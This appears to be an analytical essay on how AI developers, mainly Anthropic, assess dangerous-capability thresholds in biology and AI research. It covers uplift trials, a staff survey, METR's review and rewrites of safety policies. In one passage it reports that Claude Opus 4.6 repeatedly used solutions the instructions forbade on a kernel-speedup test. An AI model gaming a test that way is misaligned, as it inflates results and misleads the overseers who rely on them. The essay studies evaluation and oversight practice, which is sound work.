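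Anthropic had other evidence. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Everyone in the uplift trial made critical errors, whichever model they used. No model could design DNA fragments that both assembled correctly and evaded the screening that DNA suppliers use. These findings may well justify the conclusion, but Anthropic didn't explain how much weight it gave them or how they resolved the doubt raised by the middle-zone scores.

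Anthropic often pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman argues, this doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was above the threshold, or by how much, so Sonnet 4 might have been above it too.

Anthropic had a commercial reason not to put filters on Sonnet 4, but it had already built them for Opus 4, so extending them would have cost less than building them from scratch.

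### What would have changed the developer's mind

Stein-Perlman mainly complains that developers publish scores without explaining how they interpret them or what scores would have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI didn't say what biology results would have changed its conclusion about o3, and Google DeepMind didn't say what results would have changed its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had a cut-off for Deep Research's hacking score but kept it private. Anthropic published cut-offs but mostly didn't say which ones its decision depended on.

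Developers have some good reasons for not disclosing more. Anthropic keeps certain biology thresholds and results private because they are sensitive, but shows its full assessment to outside testing partners. A decision based on a dozen imperfect tests also can't be reduced to one number. At OpenAI, reaching a cut-off only prompts the Safety Advisory Group to look more closely before it decides on a rating.

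A developer can still name the evidence it relied on most. OpenAI could have written that it rated o3 below High because novices in a trial still failed at a particular stage, or because experts expected them to fail. It could have added that it would change the rating if novices began to succeed. Without such a commitment, a developer can explain away each high score as it arrives, and outsiders cannot check whether it would have accepted any score as proof of a dangerous capability.

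Comparisons with earlier models make it easier to read strong results as reassuring. Google DeepMind noted that many of the concepts in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were already available from Gemini 2.0. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had also cleared. If each model is 10 percent better than the last, no single step looks alarming, but the eleventh model is about 2.6 times as good as the first. Anthropic recognised this danger when it said that a test for its next biology threshold could have a "frog-boiling effect", and it therefore declined to treat the result as strong evidence that the capability was absent.

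These decisions are mixed evidence that developers reached the conclusions they wanted. Reading Sonnet 4's virology scores against the upper cut-off is a judgement call one would expect from a company that wanted to clear the model. But Anthropic refused to clear Opus 4 even though its uplift score met the company's own standard, Google DeepMind announced a cybersecurity alert, and OpenAI warned that its models were about to cross a threshold. A company trying only to look safe would not have done any of these things. Stein-Perlman also allows that some of the unexplained choices may be better justified than the reports suggest.

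### High scores and success in a laboratory

The best reply to Stein-Perlman is that answering questions about biology is very different from growing a virus. A novice has to obtain materials, handle them correctly, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and fix it by hand. They might fail at these steps even with a model that answers every question correctly.

The virology troubleshooting test, made by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, comes closer to this work than most exams. Its questions combine text with images and ask about problems in laboratory experiments. In the hardest version, which requires picking every correct statement and no incorrect one, experts averaged 22.1 percent. All of the Claude models that Anthropic compared did better, so models can beat experts on more than textbook facts.

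But a high score on the same test can't by itself show that a model has crossed the High threshold. Even GPT-4o, from May 2024, beat the average expert on the easier version that OpenAI uses. If that were enough, OpenAI should have rated GPT-4o High as well. The questions also describe the problem to the model, whereas a novice in a laboratory would first have to recognise it.

Uplift trials test more directly whether the information in a model reaches the people using it. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group scored an average of 25 percent, compared with 42 percent for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for the group with Opus 4. Participants therefore got at least some useful information from the models. But they only wrote plans, and the plans still contained critical errors. Anthropic calls text-based trials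 a much weaker proxy for the real task.

The trial also suggests that knowledge scores are a poor guide to uplift. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tied on the bioweapons knowledge questions, yet people using Opus 4 scored 21 points higher in the trial than people using Sonnet 4. The evidence is weak because the groups were small and the grading of the questions was unreliable. If the finding holds, developers can't infer high uplift from a high knowledge score or rule it out from a mediocre one.

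Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial for biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could fairly say that their tests didn't measure real-world success, but by that comparison neither had reported a human trial, which would have come closer to measuring it.

Laboratory skill may also be less of a barrier than the reply assumes. Anthropic found that the experts it surveyed generally thought hands-on knowledge was important, though some suspected that people overstate its importance. The company was unsure who was right and had funded longer studies. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says it is hard to judge the danger from high scores. One possibility it considers is that the tests are informative and some amateurs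 are just becoming able to develop biological weapons.

The reply therefore defeats the argument that a high score proves danger, but it doesn't give a developer grounds for saying that the danger is absent. For example, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab said it could not rule out that most of the models it had tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, and that any stronger claim would need more detailed study of how an attack might happen.

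The reply also makes it harder to defend treating Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high cut-offs by arguing that tests miss much of what makes a model useful in practice, such as long-term memory, but then couldn't see why Anthropic thought only one of the two models might be dangerous.

### What later evidence showed

No public evidence has since shown that any of these models had crossed the threshold when its developer said it hadn't. But nobody has published a test that would establish whether a model has crossed the biology threshold.

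OpenAI soon changed how it treated models like o3. In June 2025, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High for biology. The following month, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT Agent. The company wrote in *ChatGPT Agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had applied the safeguards as a precaution.

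Stein-Perlman found, in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, that ChatGPT Agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. Yet OpenAI rated o3 below High in April and ChatGPT Agent High in July. In April, it treated the lack of proof that o3 could help a novice make a weapon as a reason for the lower rating, but in July it rated ChatGPT Agent High without such proof. OpenAI would probably have rated o3 High too if it had applied the July standard in April, though that wouldn't show that o3 could help a novice make a weapon. In August, OpenAI still treated o3 as below High when it used o3 as the benchmark for clearing gpt-oss.

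Deep Research's cybersecurity rating has held up best. Deep Research ran on an early version of o3, and even the finished o3 couldn't complete either of OpenAI's simulated attacks without being given part of the solution.

The later record covers only Gemini 2.5 Pro's successors. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro model card*, a third-party summary, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert level and that Google keeps safeguards active against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. This fits Google DeepMind's forecast that a later model might cross the cybersecurity threshold, but it doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed the biology threshold.

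Anthropic now treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much later model in the Sonnet line, as having the capabilities in the company's lower category of chemical and biological risk, and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5.5 is too different from Sonnet 4 for this to show that the 2025 decision about Sonnet 4 was wrong. Anthropic said at the time that it planned further analysis and testing to extend Sonnet 4's uplift trial, but didn't expect the results to change its decision. A larger trial with the released version of Sonnet 4 would be the most direct way to find out whether the decision was right.

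## When staff opinion replaces saturated tests: Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for AI research, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 staff members and concluded that the model fell below the threshold. It published many details of the process and showed METR more, so outsiders can follow how it reached that conclusion.

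### The tests that stopped working

Anthropic built its automated tests from machine-learning problems. In one, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold speedup represents about one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speedup about eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. It ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best result.

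| Task | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 100× | 190× with the standard scaffold, 427× with an experimental one |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Build a scaffold that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot (two versions) | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of test cases | 98.2% of basic cases, 65.8% of complex ones |
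| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |

The model fell short only on the forecasting task and the complex compiler cases. On the kernel task, its speedup was equivalent to slightly less than a day of expert work with one scaffold and more than a week with another. Anthropic took this as a sign that the available tools were limiting the model. But a large speedup can overstate a model's skill. In two parts of a kernel test, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions had forbidden.

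Passing these tests didn't show that the model could replace a researcher, because the tasks were short and self-contained and Anthropic had designed them only to rule the capability out. The thresholds also weren't well ordered by difficulty. On 45 programming problems meant for a lower level of ability, Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, just below the threshold of 22.5. Mowshowitz thought one could still reasonably read the mixed results as "close, but not there yet". Anthropic called the research tests saturated or nearly so and said it would stop using them.

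### The survey

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, had more than a 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the original split, but its conclusions cite the result that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job.

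Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would make it concede that a model had crossed the threshold. It wrote only that it would expect many, from most or all of its research areas, if a model had crossed it.

Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who have used a model little are poorly placed to judge it. Either choice is defensible, though the new one probably made the model look weaker. The median respondent reported a productivity gain of 100 percent, and Anthropic noted that the estimates were more modest than those from heavy users.

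To answer the question, staff also had to guess what better scaffolding could achieve, just after an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's kernel result. Mowshowitz hoped everyone who answered knew about that scaffold.

The comments gave Anthropic better evidence than the count did. Staff wrote that the model missed the consequences of changes that no test covered, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. Some had seen it finish a week's entry-level work in less than a day, but with a person guiding it. Anthropic's records of internal use also showed that the model failed a significant number of real tasks that a new researcher would have found straightforward.

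Such failures matter because the threshold required full automation, and a model that regularly fails at ordinary parts of a job can't take over the whole job. Developers can therefore deny this capability on good evidence more easily than one in biology or hacking, where a model may already be dangerous if it helps an attacker with one stage of a weapon. This holds only if a better scaffold wouldn't fix the failures.

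### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, rated the risk from automated research as very low. In the summary, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "far from" able to fully automate research in key fields, but in the body it wrote only that the model was not at "(or very close to)" that point. In the system card, it had described "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", but that was about the easier job of an entry-level researcher.

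METR examined the argument between March and April and published its findings in May as *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which grades each objection by how much it affects the conclusion. METR considered the range of available answers a significant problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people enter any number.

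Mowshowitz had similarly argued in February that someone who sees a 10 percent chance of the capability has not ruled it out. Ten percent was also within the disputed range of the decision model, and a survey with Anthropic's options can't identify respondents who hold that estimate.

METR rated the survey's wording as a minor problem. Anthropic had titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in its opening that it was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR did not object to Anthropic telling staff what the survey was for, but thought the title, opening and table label could all have nudged them towards answers that made the model look weaker.

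METR rated the follow-up as another minor problem. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, but it had received only summaries of those exchanges. Mowshowitz was more suspicious and wondered whether the messages had amounted to a reminder of how important it was not to answer yes.

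Even if the conversations were neutral, Anthropic had checked only the alarming answers, which is one sign of a motivated process. It could have contacted everyone whose answers seemed inconsistent, including anyone who said "unlikely" but reported an enormous productivity gain.

The small sample also limits what the survey can show. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had really said no, up to 17 percent of technical staff could still have disagreed (1 − 0.05^(1/16), at 95 percent confidence). METR rated the sample size as a minor problem. It was more concerned that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. They overestimated the tools, so poor judgement needn't have favoured Anthropic. But METR was especially doubtful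 that staff could estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities when they had hardly used it.

METR also found that Anthropic had recorded a no for one of the five people it contacted, though that person had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote that an accurate summary would say that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and that one hadn't directly answered. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. One answer makes little difference to the estimate, but Anthropic did not have enough evidence to claim that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

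Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for instance if models ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that models would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but wanted to see an argument for it.

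METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, gave some further support. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

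### How a biased process can be right

METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion and reject its argument because the quality of the survey had no bearing on whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. The survey's quality affected only how much anyone should have learned from its result.

Suppose a developer's process clears 95 percent of the models that are below a threshold, but also 60 percent of those above it (invented figures). If a given model has a 5 percent chance of being above the threshold, that chance falls to about 3 percent once the process has cleared it. The developer is right 97 times in 100, almost entirely because the model was unlikely to be dangerous to begin with. If the chance was 50 percent before the process, it is still 39 percent after the model is cleared. The process would have an excellent record while models were weak, but it would become unreliable as they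 became more capable, which is when the developer would need it.

The bias in the survey matters even though Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6. Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold. If it had used the same form and follow-up for one of those models, it might well have got the same answer.

There is less evidence that commercial pressure caused the bias. Anthropic published the original split of the answers and the 427-fold speedup, and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". Conceding that the model had crossed the threshold would also have added few new obligations under the policy Anthropic applied. A model above the threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a report arguing that Anthropic had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic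 had already promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and it prepared one for Opus 4.6.

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the nonprofit MIRI whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw it differently. He thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt to development. If he is right, Anthropic had much less at stake in the decision about Opus 4.6 because it had already weakened those commitments.

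### The evidence in August

By its August 2026 report, Anthropic had reworded the threshold to cover the replacement of its whole research staff or a doubling in the pace of progress. It also had a new test, CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company left out problems that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent.

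These scores are better evidence than the February survey, because Anthropic named a threshold and its best model fell 22 points short. But the threshold is Anthropic's own estimate, and the drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests that the test doesn't closely track general ability. The test also covers only one part of research, finding the cause of a known problem. A model that reached 85 percent might still be unable to choose what to work on, so Anthropic would again have to rely on judgement.

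According to Mowshowitz, many engineers now said that models might be able to replace junior employees entirely within several months. In February that answer would have counted against the denial, but the reworded threshold also covered senior researchers, whom nobody thought the models could replace. Mowshowitz, who criticised much of the report, agreed that Claude couldn't yet do the work of the entire staff.

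Anthropic needed different evidence to deny that progress had doubled. It used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its Opus models were on the existing trend line and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic believed that AI assistance had not caused the jump to Mythos. Test scores can't show what caused the jump, so a developer has room to favour the answer it prefers.

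Other figures suggested a real acceleration but were poor measures of it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

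### METR's estimate in November

METR then investigated the pace of Anthropic's research with access to unpublished data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so METR's central estimate falls on it and the range extends well above and below it. This helps explain why METR said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold.

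Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

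In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She estimates that people must work roughly ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits her estimate but is the kind of self-report METR had warned against in May. Cotra quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing from early November, which said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of its pace.

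Anthropic still denies that its models could replace all of its researchers, and independent tests are also becoming less able to check this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the figure was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

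These results don't contradict Anthropic's denial, because a research project can last months and a decision about which project to pursue is hard to score. The best evidence for the denial is still that Anthropic's researchers do work its models can't take over. That is a good reason to believe that the models haven't fully replaced the researchers, but it gives little idea of how far they are from doing so.

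## Rewriting thresholds and what follows from crossing them

Anthropic changed its AI research threshold three times between February and July 2026, so in August it judged its models against a different threshold from the one in its February staff survey. A developer that rewrites a threshold can keep denying that its models have crossed it, even if their test results stay the same. It can also keep the threshold but reduce what it must do once a model crosses it, which makes the crossing easier to admit but may protect people less.

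Either change can be an honest correction, because developers wrote their early thresholds for models that didn't exist yet and were bound to get some wrong.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use such weapons. The weapons had to have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

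Anthropic replaced this wording on 26 May. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons to cross the threshold. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities would have to be able to use the model to complete the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it. Without the model, the team would have needed one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

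Suppose a model cuts the design work from three years to one, but the team still has to hire a specialist to turn the agent into a form the team can spread. The model would probably have counted as a significant help under the February wording, but it doesn't meet the May wording because the team still needs the specialist.

Anthropic also made the threshold stricter in two ways. The weapon now needs only the potential to cause damage comparable to COVID-19's. And Anthropic compares the team's prospects with those of a team that has only the best AI models of 2023, so it can't dismiss a model's help because last year's model offered nearly as much.

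The only reason Anthropic gives in the policy's changelog is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic made the change the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold.

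This doesn't show that the models had crossed the old threshold, because Anthropic wrote only that they "may" give such uplift, and the old threshold concerned more destructive weapons. But it would have been much harder to deny that the models met the February wording. Mowshowitz thinks a model substituting for scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that one.

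If a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It had already done much of this for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz describes "draconian classifiers on everything biological", but also accuses the company of moving the goalposts. Until it began to relax those classifiers, Anthropic therefore gained little by concluding that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold.

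### Four versions of the AI research threshold

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first described required ASL-3 protections. It also added a threshold for AI research at that time, which it has since revised repeatedly.

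| In force from | Wording or main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Lower level: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Upper level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | To clarify which safeguards each level needs |
| 24 February 2026 | One level: "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Part of a complete rewrite |
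| 2 April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 8 July 2026 | Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI, or models must be able to replace the whole research staff | A steady or slowing pace should not count |

The February change had the largest effect. Anthropic dropped its lower level, which it had described two weeks earlier as increasingly hard to rule out. This also removed its duty to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry as a whole make a similar argument, at the higher threshold. As GovAI points out, Anthropic had already used the two-years-in-one test to define its upper level, so it didn't invent an easier test for itself.

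In April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold refers to doubling progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. That makes the threshold harder to meet, since Cotra estimates that doubling productivity would fall far short of doubling progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each normally triple, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). This is also the more natural reading of the February text, so the clarification seems fair. Anthropic was less clear about how much it had changed. It said on its website that neither of the April edits significantly altered the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the changelog.

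Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former speed, but help from AI models kept it at the old speed. Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though the models had doubled the pace from what it would have been without them. Anthropic argues that whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out the gains from AI, so there would be no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration. That is sensible if the threshold is meant to detect only a runaway acceleration, but it would not register that the company already depended heavily on AI to do its research.

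Anthropic did not make the threshold impossible to reach, since it conceded it in November.

### Security rules just before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard the model would have to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic could therefore meet the standard even if a skilled employee could steal the model's weights.

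Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without filters. It said these people were more likely to get past the filters with a prompt than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. This is a reasonable argument about probabilities, but a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unfiltered copy.

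Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite, recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required that even technical employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls unrealistic in the time the company had. He describes the less demanding reading as "achievable but not very ambitious" and thinks Anthropic probably met it even without its limits on how fast data could leave its systems. If the stricter reading of the old text was correct, Anthropic would have had to delay Opus 4 or break its own rule.

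That March, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. It considered the commitment needlessly complex, and dropped it two months before Opus 4 became its first ASL-3 model. The decision appears in the changelog but not in Anthropic's website summary of the same update. When *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised the change, a spokesperson denied that the company could revise its commitments at any time and pointed to its approval process.

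### The end of the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

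Karnofsky gives another reason, and his account is the most direct insider evidence of the pressure to deny dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had conceded that a model had reached one of its higher thresholds, it would have had to protect the model's weights against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach those thresholds within two years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

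Karnofsky doesn't think the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments led it to make any unreasonable decisions. As an employee, he had a reason to vouch for the company's past judgements, and because he was defending a change he had led, he also had a reason to stress the harm done by the old rule. But a company gains little by admitting to such pressure, which makes that part of his account more credible.

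His remedy was to make conceding less costly. The earlier decision model, with its invented figures, illustrates what this might achieve. In that model, conceding costs the developer $500 million and a wrong denial costs it $2 billion, so it concedes only when it puts the probability of danger above 25 percent. If it adopts a weaker rule, under which conceding costs $50 million but prevents only a fifth of the harm, it will concede at any probability above 12.5 percent (0.05 ÷ (0.2 × 2)).

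If the probability of danger is 20 percent, the developer would deny the danger under the strict rule, with an expected loss to everyone of $4 billion, and concede it under the weaker rule, with an expected loss of about $3.3 billion. At 40 percent, it would concede the danger under both rules, but the expected loss would be $0.5 billion under the strict rule and about $6.5 billion under the weaker one. The weaker rule leads to more honest statements and slightly reduces the expected loss in doubtful cases, but it gives up most of the strict rule's protection when the danger is more likely.

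That comparison assumes the developer would have kept the strict rule. GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If GovAI was right, Anthropic gave up a promise it would have broken, and GovAI prefers that it admit this openly than break the promise later. But GovAI also notes that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report in which the developer calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment won't get the same reaction.

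Anthropic acknowledged crossing its AI research threshold nine months after removing the pause requirement, as Karnofsky's argument would predict. But research had also accelerated, and the company had reasons to tell investors that it had. We therefore can't tell how much removing the requirement contributed to the acknowledgment.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon match its model can make strong safety arguments and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the AI research threshold, so rewriting that threshold also changed when the promises take effect. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances.

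### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause always had an exception. The first version of its policy reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, as GovAI recounts, broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government.

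OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the last one gets easier to meet as the other developer's safeguards get weaker.

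Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model reached the highest threshold, critical, only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor had already released a model that was equally helpful for that scenario, Meta could conclude that its own fell below the threshold, however dangerous both were.

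In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic tried to limit how much it justifies decisions by the risks that other companies' models already pose. If a decision rests largely on this reasoning, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution to them is small. GovAI worries that other companies will copy the rewrite's weaker commitments without its new reporting.

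### Telling a correction from a convenience

Critics think a rule isn't a commitment if the company can rewrite it as a model approaches the threshold. In the replies to Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes because this kind of policy was so new, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to become billionaires when the company sold shares.

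Karnofsky answers the general objection by pointing to Anthropic's experience with ASL-3. Nine months after adopting those protections, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He expects a long period in which a developer cannot show whether the risk is low or high, and thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. He also credits the old policy with making Anthropic build filters it would not otherwise have built. He thinks strict requirements work when they are ambitious but achievable, and otherwise distort risk assessment.

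Another LessWrong commenter identified a weakness in the argument about less careful rivals. A developer that keeps up with a reckless rival by moving just as fast is no longer the careful one, so its lead may not be worth protecting. Anthropic can answer that it still publishes more and kept its existing safeguards, but this answer becomes weaker with each safeguard it gives up.

The circumstances of a change are some guide to whether it was a correction.

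| Change | Timing | Direction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Looser | A paragraph |
| Entry-level threshold and pause removed, February 2026 | Two weeks after Anthropic called the threshold hard to rule out | Looser, with new reporting duties | A detailed public defence |
| Novel weapons, May 2026 | The month before Mythos 5 | Mostly looser | One phrase |
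| AI research, July 2026 | A week before the cut-off date for the August risk report | Looser | A paragraph |

Suspicious timing proves little by itself, because a developer often discovers what is wrong with a threshold when it has to apply it. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the February rewrite for about a year, so he didn't devise it in response to Claude Opus 4.6. The direction of the changes is better evidence. If the early thresholds were simply inaccurate, correcting them should make some easier to cross. Anthropic did lower the damage requirement for new weapons, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. But each of the four main changes made it easier to conclude that a model lacked a capability or reduced what the company had to do.

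Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not be able to object until afterwards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust, without needing agreement from anyone outside Anthropic's governance.

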